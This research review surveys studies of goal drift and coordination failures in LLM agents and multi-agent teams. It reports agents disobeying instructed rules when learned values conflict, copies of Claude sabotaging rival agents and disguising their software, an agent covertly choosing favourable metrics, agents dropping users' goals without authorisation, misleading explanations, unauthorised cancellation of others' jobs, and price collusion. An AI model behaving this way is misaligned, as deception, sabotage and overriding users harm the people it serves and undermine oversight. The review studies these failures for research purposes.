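Agents can also pursue a sub-goal when it doesn't serve their main goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep searching after they have found what they need, and verifiers that reject good answers because they give too much weight to avoiding any doubt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always succeeded at a game in which it had to collect a key to unlock a door. When the key had no use, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. When a useless key was on one of two paths, the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs.

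Values that a model learned in training can also conflict with its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and a rule to follow throughout. One rule was to send out user records without anonymising them. GPT-5 mini followed this rule until the researchers added code comments in favour of privacy, and then broke it almost every time. Another rule was to skip a repeated security check to save time. With comments in favour of more security, GPT-5 mini had broken this rule in every run by the ninth request.

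The same model rarely drifted when the rule favoured privacy or security and the comments argued against it. Many people would approve of an agent that protects users' privacy, but a teammate expecting complete records will still receive anonymised ones. Learned values don't always favour privacy, however. Another model, Grok Code Fast 1, broke a privacy rule when comments stressed how useful the full data would be.

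### Looking inside the model

In *Drift No More*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of drift in hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces text. They recorded 200 conversations, each among ten agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. An AI judge labelled each of the 14,832 turns as coherent or drifted, and people who checked 200 turns agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time.

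For every turn, Pramanik and colleagues measured how closely the agent's hidden state matched the patterns for its task, role and the current state of the shared work. All three measures averaged about 0.80 in coherent turns and 0.43 in drifted ones. They also tended to fall together, with correlations of 0.78 between task and role, 0.74 between task and shared state, and 0.72 between role and shared state. An agent working from outdated information is therefore likely to be drifting from its task and role as well.

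Their intervention, ATLAS, adjusts the hidden state *h* before the model produces each token. It combines the patterns for task, role and shared state into a matrix *K* and changes *h* to *h* + α*Kh*, where α sets the strength of the correction. This amplifies the parts of *h* that match the patterns, especially where the patterns overlap, by at most 15%. After each turn, ATLAS also updates the pattern for the shared state so that old information fades.

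In a test of memory over long conversations, a team of 12 agents scored 54.1% with ATLAS, compared with 49.3% for the best alternative. The agents using ATLAS kept to their roles 93.5% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the strongest competitor. The team still scored 52.1% without the adjustment to hidden states, so much of the benefit came from other parts of the system. Adjusting for only one or two of the three patterns gave lower scores than not adjusting at all.

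Pramanik and colleagues also removed the three patterns from the hidden states, which lowered performance by 7.2 points. Removing random patterns lowered it by only 0.8 points, so the model seems to use the ones they identified. But a hidden state that no longer matches the task could belong to a confused agent as easily as to one with a new goal. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

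### Has the goal changed, or has the agent made a mistake?

An agent that departs from its goal may be pursuing a different one, but it may also have forgotten the goal, misunderstood it or failed to carry it out. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes abandoning a plan from losing track of what the goal refers to. For instance, an agent picking items might stop keeping fragile ones apart, or it might still try to but no longer know which ones are fragile. Reminding the agent of its goal would not fix the second failure. Arjmandi's experiment is too small to show how common each failure is.

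Behaviour can rule out some explanations for drift. Arike and colleagues compared each agent with the same model working without pressure, so a general lack of investing skill can't explain the drift they found. Rewording the instructions can reveal a misunderstanding. After inheriting a history containing drift, GPT-5 mini fully returned to the profit goal only after Menon and colleagues told it explicitly that its budget included the stocks it already held. Reversing the goals can help distinguish forgetting from preference, because an agent that only forgets its instructions should fail about equally in both directions. GPT-5 mini failed mostly in one direction, which suggests a preference.

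An agent's statement about its goal is useful but not conclusive evidence. Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end of each run which goal they were following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a drifted goal, while GPT-4o mini did in most runs. When the only challenge was returning from a temporary goal to the original one, the drifted answers nearly always mixed the two, which fits a change in priority weights better than a complete change of goal. The newer models in Menon and colleagues' tests often named the right goal but still failed to follow it. They may have been unable to work out how to correct the fund, or they may have given the goal too little weight.

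Saebo and colleagues used a program to check whether the code broke the rule and an AI judge to look for signs that the agent had planned to break it. When GPT-5 mini restored the security check it had been told to skip, the judge classified this as deliberate. This is some of the clearest evidence that an agent knowingly put another aim ahead of its instructions. In another test, the agent was told to write passwords into the code, and there were no comments urging it to do otherwise. GPT-5 mini increasingly broke this rule too, but the judge found little sign of intent, so these may have been mistakes.

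These methods can detect a goal change only if it affects what an agent does or says. Kim and colleagues point out that when an agent doesn't respond to a revised goal, one can't tell from its behaviour whether the model represents that goal internally.

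## What happens to a team of language-model agents when its objective changes?

An agent that ignores a new goal wastes its own work. If it is the only one on its team that was told about the change, its teammates waste their work too. The most direct test of this problem so far is a set of simulations by Kim and colleagues. Teams reached a new objective only if their agents both adopted it and passed it on, and even then many ran out of time. However, most of the teams followed fixed scripts, and the small language model the researchers also tested struggled even when the objective stayed the same.

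Teams can also lose sight of an objective that nobody has changed. Several studies describe this, but none reliably estimates how often it happens.

### From repairing pipes to delivering water

Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents repairing a fictional water network. An authorised update changes their task to delivering bottled water, but an old rule against using a protected route still applies. Agent A receives the update and replies "Understood" but keeps repairing. Agent B has lost its connection and also keeps repairing. Their actions look the same, although A ignored the update and B never received it. If both eventually deliver the water, the wasted work won't be visible in the final result. The agents might also receive a false message that the protected route is now open, which an agent that has rightly adopted the new goal must still reject.

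The simulation has three agents. Each has a repair task, a delivery task and an obligation that it must meet whatever the objective is. A run normally lasts 18 turns, and each agent takes one action per turn. A repair takes eight turns of work, a delivery takes two and the obligation usually takes one.

The agents can't see the authoritative objective or one another's plans. They learn about a change only from a notice, which at first goes to one agent and takes one to three turns to arrive. That agent can acknowledge the notice, adopt the new objective or relay the notice to a teammate, and each action uses a turn. Acknowledging the notice doesn't change the agent's plan. The agent also can't tell from its work that the objective has changed, because the simulator reports progress on an obsolete task just as it does on a useful one.

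Kim and colleagues tested six kinds of disturbance, each with six timings. They scripted the agents to follow a particular policy so that they would know the cause of each failure.

| Disturbance | Acknowledge, adopt and relay | Only acknowledge | Adopt but don't relay | Trust every notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery replaces repair | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| The goal changes, but a restriction and unfinished duties remain | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
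| The goal changes while one agent is cut off | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| The goal changes while one agent joins and another leaves | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| The usual route closes, but the goal stays the same | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| A false notice announces a new goal | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Total completed | 24 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 18 of 36 |

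The totals overstate how well teams handled a changed objective when they only acknowledged notices or didn't relay them. All 12 of these teams' successes came from cases in which the objective never really changed. When it did change, they completed none of 24 cases, while teams that followed the full procedure completed 12.

Trusting every notice worked as well as following the full procedure until a notice was false. Agents under a fifth policy kept trying forbidden shortcuts and completed nothing. The simulator blocked all 1,533 of their attempts, which is the only reason they never broke the rule.

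### Why careful teams ran out of time

The full procedure failed in half of the cases with a real change of goal, mostly because communication took too many turns. In the slowest case, the objective changes on turn 4 and the notice reaches agent A on turn 7. A acknowledges it on turn 8, adopts the new goal on turn 9, and relays the notice to B and C on turns 10 and 11. B receives it on turn 13 and C on turn 14. Each then acknowledges the notice, adopts the new goal, and relays the notice to two teammates that already have it. By then, B has one turn left for a delivery that takes two, and C has none.

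Kim and colleagues also scripted a more efficient protocol. The agent that first receives the notice relays it to everyone before doing anything else. The others don't send it back unless they have reason to think the first agent has left, and they start work before acknowledging anything. In the slowest case, B and C would now receive the notice on turns 11 and 12, with enough time to adopt the goal and deliver the water.

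This protocol completed 35 of the 36 cases, and all 36 when runs lasted 36 turns. The original procedure also improved with more time, completing 34. In its two failures, the only agent that knew about the change could leave before telling anyone. When Kim and colleagues removed either adopting or relaying from the efficient protocol, it completed only 12 cases, even with 36 turns.

Joint intentions theory requires an agent to tell its teammates when a shared goal no longer applies. These results suggest that the agent should tell them before starting on the new goal. Suppose the warehouse owner tells the picker that gift orders now come first. For every minute the picker works on gift orders before forwarding the message, the packer and the shipper can each spend a minute on the wrong orders.

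### Uninformed or unresponsive?

A team that fails after its goal changes may need better communication, or it may need agents that act on what they already know. Simple success measures can't show which. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this by constructing three runs in which agent A received and acknowledged a notice of the change. In one run, A then continued with the old task. In another, agent B continued with the old task, not having heard of the change. In the third, A attempted a forbidden shortcut. All three runs failed with the same results, as no required tasks were completed and one agent had acknowledged the notice.

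Kim and colleagues therefore check what each agent had received before it acted. They count work on the old objective as informed if the agent had already received the notice, and as uninformed if it hadn't. Teams that only acknowledged notices produced 89 instances of informed obsolete work. Teams that didn't relay them produced 375 instances of uninformed obsolete work. Both kinds of team completed exactly 12 cases, but a more reliable message system would help only the teams whose agents hadn't heard. (The scripts made the agents fail in these ways, so the counts show that the method can separate the two problems, not how common each one is.)

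Average response times can also mislead. In one case, an agent adopted the new goal just before it left, and its two teammates never received the notice. Averaging only the agents that responded would make this team look quick to adapt, although no agent did any work towards the new goal.

### When a language model takes the test

Kim and colleagues also ran teams of three agents on Qwen3 4B, a small open model. These teams failed all three runs in which nothing changed. They completed 15 of the 18 required tasks but tried 78 times to work on tasks that were already finished or belonged to a teammate.

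When the goal changed from repair to delivery, the teams completed 9 of 18 tasks. Only one agent per run received notice of the change. None of these agents adopted the new goal, and together they spent 12 turns working on the old one after receiving the notice. The agents never adopted a false goal either, but this is weak evidence of good judgement, since they didn't adopt the legitimate one.

The model passed every test in which it was told to acknowledge, adopt or relay a notice, but when told to do all three in order, it acknowledged the notice three times.

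Because of these weaknesses, the next experiment gave the model a summary of its remaining work and a filter that removed bad options, such as forbidden routes. The filter also stopped the agent from working until it adopted any legitimate new goal it had received. The experiment therefore tested whether the agent would tell others about the new goal, not whether it would accept it.

In a trial run, the assisted agent started on its own delivery before it told both teammates about the change. In response, Kim and colleagues added a guard that blocks the agent's own work until it has sent every required notice. The agent must still choose to send each notice and use a turn to do so. The researchers compared this guard with other kinds of help in four new cases, each with one language-model agent and two scripted teammates.

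| Help added to the assisted agent | Cases completed | Units of required work done | Notices received |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 4 | 33 of 39 | 9 of 12 |
| A general reminder to coordinate | 0 of 4 | 31 of 39 | 11 of 12 |
| Advice about routes | 0 of 4 | 33 of 39 | 11 of 12 |
| Unsent notices come before other work | 4 of 4 | 39 of 39 | 12 of 12 |

The reminder and the advice about routes got more notices to their recipients, but the teams completed no more cases. Sending the first notice sooner wasn't enough either. In one case, the agent without extra help relayed its first notice on turn 8, a turn earlier than the agent with the guard, but it never told one of its teammates, and the team finished only five of six tasks. With the guard, both teammates had the notice by turn 12, and the team finished all six tasks.

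Four cases with one small model are too few to show how reliable the guard would be elsewhere. The scripted teammates also responded predictably, and the simulator never lost a message it had accepted. More capable models might need less help, or they might get further and fail in ways this model didn't. The experiment didn't test several agents revising their goals on their own initiative.

### When an agent's role takes over

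Agents can stop serving the team's objective even when nobody has changed it. An agent can give its own role too much weight, like the warehouse shipper that pursues only its schedule. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* tests a remedy in a team that answers questions by searching for information. A planner divides up the question, two searchers gather evidence, a verifier checks it and a summariser writes the answer. If the verifier is too strict, the team repeats its searches and sometimes produces a worse answer.

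The remedy is a steering agent that sees the team's overall goal and reviews work as it passes from one role to the next. It can let the work through, attach advice or send it back. To train it, the researchers restarted the team from the same point several times, with different interventions and with none, and rewarded the interventions that led to better answers.

Without steering, the team scored 42.5 out of 100 for how closely the wording of its answers matched the reference answers. With a trained steering agent at every handover, it scored 47.8. An untrained steering agent lowered the score to 35.3 and increased the team's actions per question from 9.2 to 24.1. This suggests that a steering agent without training can add to the needless revision it is supposed to prevent.

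The trained agent raised the score on all four sets of questions that require combining several facts, but lowered it on two of the three simpler sets. Because it ran on a stronger model than the agents it supervised, some of the improvement may have come from its better advice about searching rather than from bringing the team back to its goal.

Agents' role-specific goals can also distort what a whole organisation believes. Rohit Krishnan's essay *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, on Strange Loop Canon, describes a simulated service company that had to deal with an outage at an important customer. Its five agents were responsible for operations, finance, customers, engineering and compliance.

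The finance agent attributed the problem to "release timing" and left out a decision to withhold an approval. The engineering agent relied on that account and didn't mention the decision at all. The operations agent updated the work order from the engineering agent's version. By the sixth round, the company's records no longer included the cause. The billing system had also stopped timing the outage, although the outage had lasted long enough for the company to owe a review and a credit.

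All five agents received decisive evidence in the fifth round but kept to their earlier accounts. Pressure from the company's leadership made no apparent difference. A single agent given the same scenario did not fail this way, which suggests that dividing the work contributed to the failure. The agents had their roles from the start, so this is a case of role goals working against the company's goal rather than agents changing their goals during the task.

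### Losing track of the shared work

Even when roles don't lead agents to diverge, each agent may see only part of the situation. *Improving Multi-Agent Coordination with a Drift-Aware RL Objective* (Park, Kang and Kwon) uses "coordination drift" to mean the gradual misalignment that can result from decisions that each look reasonable locally. Their system, DriCo, adds a coordinator that combines what the agents know into a shared description of the task.

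According to the system's project page, *DriCo* (2026), the coordinator detects drift by looking for agents that have incompatible sub-goals, duplicate one another's work or repeat the same actions in a loop. If there is too much drift, it updates the shared description and has the affected agents choose new sub-goals. It learns to prefer descriptions that lead to less drift.

The researchers tested DriCo in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. In a kitchen where the cooks depend heavily on each other, teams using DriCo with a seven-billion-parameter model completed 55% of their tasks, more than with any other method tested. Removing parts of the system lowered performance, and removing the shared description lowered it most.

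DriCo also reduced the three signs of drift, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had trained the coordinator to reduce them. The cooks were always trying to complete the same recipe, so the coordinator corrected their choice of sub-goals, which is closer to replanning than to goal revision. It might still help after a real change of goal, since it could put the new objective in the shared description, but these experiments didn't test that.

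Agents that all see the same messages can also lose track of the task. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) had three language-model agents with different expert personas debate a problem for seven rounds and vote on an answer after each. They recorded "problem drift" whenever the answer got worse from one round to the next. For example, if a translation scores 0.90 after one round and 0.87 after the next, the drift is 0.03.

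When the task was to summarise, paraphrase or translate a text, 75% to 89% of debates drifted at some point. In these tasks, many small changes of wording could each lower the score a little. On other tasks, 7% to 21% of debates drifted, but on questions with a single right answer, drifting meant abandoning a correct answer for a wrong one. Only 8.5% of the translation debates that drifted returned to their earlier quality, compared with 45% of those about ethical questions.

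On all ten tasks, more debates got worse than got better. This may be due to stopping too late as much as to drift, because the agents first agreed within two rounds in 99% of cases, but the experiment required them to continue for all seven.

A falling score also doesn't show that an agent's goal has changed. Eight experts examined 170 excerpts from debates that had drifted, and could give each excerpt more than one label. They found a lack of progress in 35% of the excerpts, poor feedback in 26%, and agents failing to do the task as instructed in 21%. Becker and colleagues suggest that some agents in the last group put their personas' preferences above the task, which would be a role goal overriding a team goal. The other common problems look more like poor reasoning or too much talk.

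Becker and colleagues tried two remedies for drift on 373 exam questions. Without a remedy, debates drifted on about 49 of them. Redoing the round in which the answer got worse reduced this to about 36, and adding an agent that gave feedback on the discussion reduced it to about 40. Both remedies used the correct answers to detect drift. Without those answers, a language model acting as judge detected 57% of the drifting rounds, but only 15% of the rounds it flagged had drifted.

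### How common are these failures?

MAST, a widely used classification of failures in multi-agent systems, has a category for misalignment between agents. According to *ToMAS* (2026), which builds on it, MAST distinguishes 14 kinds of failure and draws on 1,642 recorded runs of seven systems. Most of the failures came from how people specified the systems or how the agents coordinated, rather than from weaknesses in the underlying models. Clearer roles and procedures reduce the design problems, but misalignment between agents persists. Agents may exchange messages successfully and still fail to combine what each of them knows.

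This category is much broader than goal revision. It includes any failure to keep track of a teammate's role, knowledge or intentions, so a packer that misreads a message would count even if no agent's goal had changed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also allows several labels for each failure, because causes often interact. The share of failures labelled as misalignment is therefore not the share that began with a change of goal.

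*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a more dramatic decline, with task success falling from 87.3% to 50.6% in teams that have drifted, a relative drop of 42%. The first signs of drift appear after a median of 73 interactions. But these numbers come from 847 simulated workflows that rely on assumptions about how language models behave and on artificial labels for correct answers. The 342 cases of drift that Rath classifies are also "projected." Yet the paper's limitations section says the data came from "enterprise applications in financial services" and refers to observation periods of up to 18 months.

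The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorts teams by a stability index that includes how often agents agree and how often people have to intervene. He reports that the less stable teams have more conflicts and more human interventions, which the index partly guarantees. The very small p-values are evidence only that the simulated groups differ. Rath's types of drift could still be useful as hypotheses, but his percentages aren't evidence of how real teams behave.

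Krishnan's experience suggests that at least some teams don't misbehave easily. In Strange Loop Canon, he lists several scenarios he tried before one produced the false company record. Agents stayed cautious when a scenario looked like a test of whether they would lie about a cause, and they kept treating a serious problem as serious when the evidence was easy to see. Agents with the power to stop an official clock used that power correctly as long as the right choice was clear.

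Some of Krishnan's early prompts told the agents to read carefully and revise outdated explanations, or described their roles in terms of integrity, and these teams stayed accurate. Letting every role see the same lasting memo also helped, and the company then behaved like "a group editing one note". Krishnan was looking for conditions that would produce a failure, so he counted these results as problems with his experiment. He doesn't report how many times he ran each scenario, but his failed attempts to make teams drift are a reason to doubt that every team eventually does.

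## What happens when each agent holds to a different goal?

In the experiments described here, researchers gave the agents different goals from the start, so the results show how different goals affect a group, but not why goals diverge.

Agents with incompatible instructions often sabotaged each other. When users' requests merely competed, teams of agents usually served the users worse than a single agent would have. Simple remedies often eliminated this disadvantage, but a remedy that worked in one setting could do nothing or cause harm in another.

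### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three copies of the same Claude model. Each copy had to rewrite a Python program on a shared machine in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, no copy knew the others existed. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had seen similar behaviour in real use. It ran 120 episodes with each model and watched the agents for four hours.

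Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents protected their own work and sabotaged the others', for example by shutting down rival programs, blocking access to the machine and disguising their own software. None had instructions to harm anyone. But a teammate that sees only the interference can mistake an agent following a conflicting instruction for an attacker, and each retaliation reinforces that belief.

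Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent gave up. In a truce, every agent agreed to a resolution. Some episodes never reached a settlement.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end at all. According to the software blog hyrax.dev, 61% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 60% of Opus 4.6's ended by force. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

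In many of the truces, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They left notes apologising, removed the harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. However, the way a run ended doesn't show how much damage the agents did first. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and only later reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated, and that they can take forceful action sooner.

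### Settling it by contest

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language. The Rust agent worked out that Rust would probably win, and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

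This is much better than sabotage as a way for agents to get along, because the fighting stopped and one version could go into service. The three instructions were also incompatible, so at least two users would be disappointed however the dispute ended.

But the losing agents had changed their goals without authorisation. Their users had not withdrawn their instructions, and may have chosen a language for reasons other than speed. A company might want Go because its programmers know it. Joint intentions theory lets an agent drop a goal that has become impossible, but these agents dropped theirs because they had agreed to accept the result of a contest, which their users had never agreed to do.

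The agents could have run the same contest, left the original program in place and sent their users the results as a recommendation. Agents that stopped and asked for a human came closer to this, because they let people choose the goal. Anthropic's definition of a truce covers both endings, so the 98% includes runs in which users did not keep control.

### When neither agent gives way

Agents can also stay stuck without attacking each other. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates an office where employees' personal agents assign people to two projects. Alice and Carol must take different projects, and one of them has to work with Bob. Both have told colleagues in confidence that they avoid Bob because of repeated harassment. Their agents can read these messages but have instructions not to reveal private information, and another agent keeps asking for their reasons.

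Each agent can give a misleading reason, reveal the secret, refuse to explain or accept the project with Bob. Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons. Most runs ended without a valid assignment because neither agent gave way.

Each agent in this deadlock is protecting its user from someone who has harassed her, so the deadlock isn't simply a malfunction. But the misleading reasons make the conflict harder to resolve, because someone who believes that Alice merely suits the other project better will look for the wrong compromise. Stronger confidentiality instructions reduced the share of agents that revealed the preference from 71% to 1%, but they couldn't make the two preferences compatible.

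Agents differ in how well they handle unreliable statements. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. In a route-choosing task, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

### One agent for everyone, or one each?

The users in the previous two experiments couldn't all get what they wanted. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and Namchittai study milder conflicts, in which users compete for something but a good compromise exists. They compare a coordinator (a single agent that serves every user) with teams in which each agent serves one user. Their 77 scenarios cover four environments, and 74 of the scenarios form a benchmark called MAMUBench.

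The table gives average results for two Claude models. The agents in these teams could send each other messages.

| Environment | What the score measures | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | Value of changes included in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
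| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |
| Group orders and bookings | Episodes that honoured one user's particular request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight token budget that is too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. One researcher needs results for an executive review on Monday, while another says Friday would be fine. A coordinator reads both requests at once, but each team agent starts with only its own user's request.

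The jobs start automatically, so if no agent intervenes, the budget goes to jobs that may never finish. A smaller share of agents intervened in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action on the jobs in teams of 4, but only 10% did in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. Low scores were associated with low participation, and even more closely with spending on unfinished jobs. This pattern resembles the warehouse example, in which every agent leaves a shared duty to the others. Team size may not fully explain the drop, because the larger teams also had different sets of jobs.

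Agents running on GPT and Qwen models had the opposite fault, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so leaving teammates' work alone can make the group worse off, even though interfering harms the user whose job is cancelled.

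An agent that shows restraint in one setting may not show it in another. In 72% of the group order and booking episodes, Opus 5 teams made at least one edit that went against the user's specific request, such as removing an item the user had asked for. Teams of the other three models did so in 65% to 77%. In one episode, Sonnet 5 agents made 519 such edits.

### Agents that had the facts and did not act

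The clinic is fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient means moving a routine appointment. Each caller has a separate agent, so teams range from 17 to 52 agents. In half the scenarios, the facts that make a patient urgent are spread across several calls.

For example, a 77-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to postpone next week's blood test. Later, his daughter calls a different agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has just started an antibiotic. According to his chart, he needs a blood test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin. His case is urgent, but an agent couldn't tell that from either call alone.

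Sonnet 5 teams often missed patients because no agent put the facts together. In these scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts about the patient by the end in only 47% of Sonnet 5's misses, compared with 80% of Opus 5's. In 57% of Opus 5's misses, the agent that last dealt with the patient already had every fact but still didn't book the patient in time. Opus 5 agents often chose a later day over moving a routine appointment, while Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer an alternative, such as a place on the waiting list.

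To remedy this, Paliskara and Namchittai gave every agent more exact instructions, telling it to look for a routine appointment it could move, to act on what it heard about a patient from another caller, and to book an urgent patient before doing anything else. The teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both results are better than the coordinators' scores in the table, but the coordinators didn't get these instructions and might have improved with them too.

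### What leads and stated priorities can do

Paliskara and Namchittai added a team lead, an extra agent that has no jobs of its own and decides how to divide the computing budget. This raised scores by 13 to 57 percentage points, depending on team size and the version of the lead. The lead helped both when it alone controlled the jobs and when it only gave advice. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value outperformed the coordinators in teams of four and eight.

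This doesn't show that a lead is better than a coordinator. Every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. The improvement could have come from the lead, the clearer priorities, or both.

The software releases help distinguish between these explanations. Four users each want a change included before a deadline, but there isn't time to test all four. In the hardest scenario, a single machine runs all the tests.

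| Added to the team | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 55% |
| A lead with no written guidance | 38% | 44% |
| All agents know the release manager's order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| All agents know the order, and the last change drops out at once | 83% | 95% |
| A lead, and all agents know the order | 45% | 67% |
| A lead, all agents know the order, and the lead drops the last change at once | 95% | 96% |
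| For comparison: a coordinator that doesn't know the order | 79% | 79% |

Both teams did worse with a lead that had no guidance. For Opus 5, the order of priority was enough without a lead. Sonnet 5 also needed a rule that someone must stand down. The rule matters because an agent can accept that its change comes last and still use the machine to test it. If that change will miss the deadline, the test uses up time that the other changes need. The comparisons involving the order of priority rest on only four or five episodes each, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

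Letting only a lead confirm group orders and bookings made almost no difference to how often Claude teams honoured the user's request. Paliskara and Namchittai reran episodes in which teams had ignored the request. Opus 5 teams honoured it in 47.4% of reruns with a lead and 45.5% of reruns with nothing changed. Sonnet 5 teams honoured it in 29.4% with a lead and 30.3% with nothing changed.

Giving agents titles didn't help much in Anthropic's tests. Teams of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some teams had a chief executive that assigned the work, others had prescribed roles, and others organised themselves. All the teams produced bad games. A lead seems most useful when the team hasn't decided its priorities and the lead has clear guidance on how to set them.

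### Is communication a cure?

The group orders failed for a different reason. Agents often placed them before reading their messages. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease asks for two inexpensive side dishes so that more of the dinner budget goes to his colleagues. Across the four models tested, the agent that placed the order or booking had been sent the user's request in 94% to 99% of cases, but had it in context at the time in only 47% to 67%. Teams honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when that agent had seen it, and 19% to 36% when it hadn't.

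Paliskara and Namchittai therefore had the software prevent the agent from completing an order while it had unread messages. In the reruns of failed episodes, this raised the share in which the agent honoured the request from 45.5% to 73.1% for Opus 5 and from 30.3% to 62.3% for Sonnet 5. Like the guard Kim and colleagues added to their agents, the rule didn't depend on the agent remembering to follow it.

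Written house rules were less dependable. They told agents not to change other people's items without permission and not to check out until everyone had ordered. In new episodes, the share of requests honoured rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. But more than 90% of the edits agents made to another user's items against the request still came before any message from that user's agent.

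Messages between agents matter more in some tasks than in others. Silent teams, whose agents can't message each other, reached only 7% of the best possible result on the computing budget with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. They also rarely honoured the particular request in group orders and bookings. But in the clinic, silent teams did as well as or better than teams with messages for four of the five models. On the episodes that both kinds of team ran, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams with messages.

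The silent clinic agents could still share information through a common calendar and patient notes. Whichever agent dealt with a patient next could read the notes in that patient's record, so nobody had to decide whom to tell. Messages may also have distracted agents from booking, though the experiment doesn't establish this. When facts were scattered, the silent teams still did worse than the coordinator for every model except Qwen3.8-max.

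Coordination also depends on whether agents have time to respond to what they hear. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on a classic puzzle in which five diners sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A diner needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up one fork and waits for the other, nobody can eat. The diners all have the same kind of goal, but they compete for the forks.

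When all five agents acted at once, Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 90% of episodes, compared with 13.3% for agents that moved at random. One round of messages before each move only reduced this to 86.7%, while three rounds reduced it to zero. In a single round, each agent can announce its plan, but the agents can't then agree on who should go first. A fixed rule that every second diner reaches for the right fork first and the others reach for the left worked as well as three rounds of messages, without any communication.

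In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents different features to add to the same software. The features were compatible, but the agents often had to change overlapping code. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now more than a year old, succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. Exchanging messages reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing.

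A private channel can help agents cooperate against everyone else. When Anthropic gave competing sellers a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices after losing the channel, because a public board showed what each seller charged.

### Different goals or divided work?

Unlike the agents in a team, a coordinator serves all the users and sees all their requests together. A team might therefore do worse because its agents have different goals or because each has only part of the information.

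A group can fail just because information is divided among its agents. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents shared the goal of choosing the better of two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were spread among individual agents. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and the other models' groups only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

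Agents with a common goal can also get in each other's way because they make similar choices. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name. Later, teams of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents produced many conflicting changes and abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents combined most of their work, but largely by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and got most of their changes accepted.

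Separate agents do better when their tasks hardly depend on each other. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects, with a forum where they could share what they learned. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside those parts. Within those parts, the group and the lone agents found a similar number per token. They found only 12 of the same flaws, so each caught some that the other missed.

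To isolate the effect of different goals, an experiment would have to change each agent's goal while keeping the agents and their information the same. None of the comparisons between teams and coordinators does this. The clinic comparison comes closest, but it changes how the information arrives while each agent still acts for one caller.

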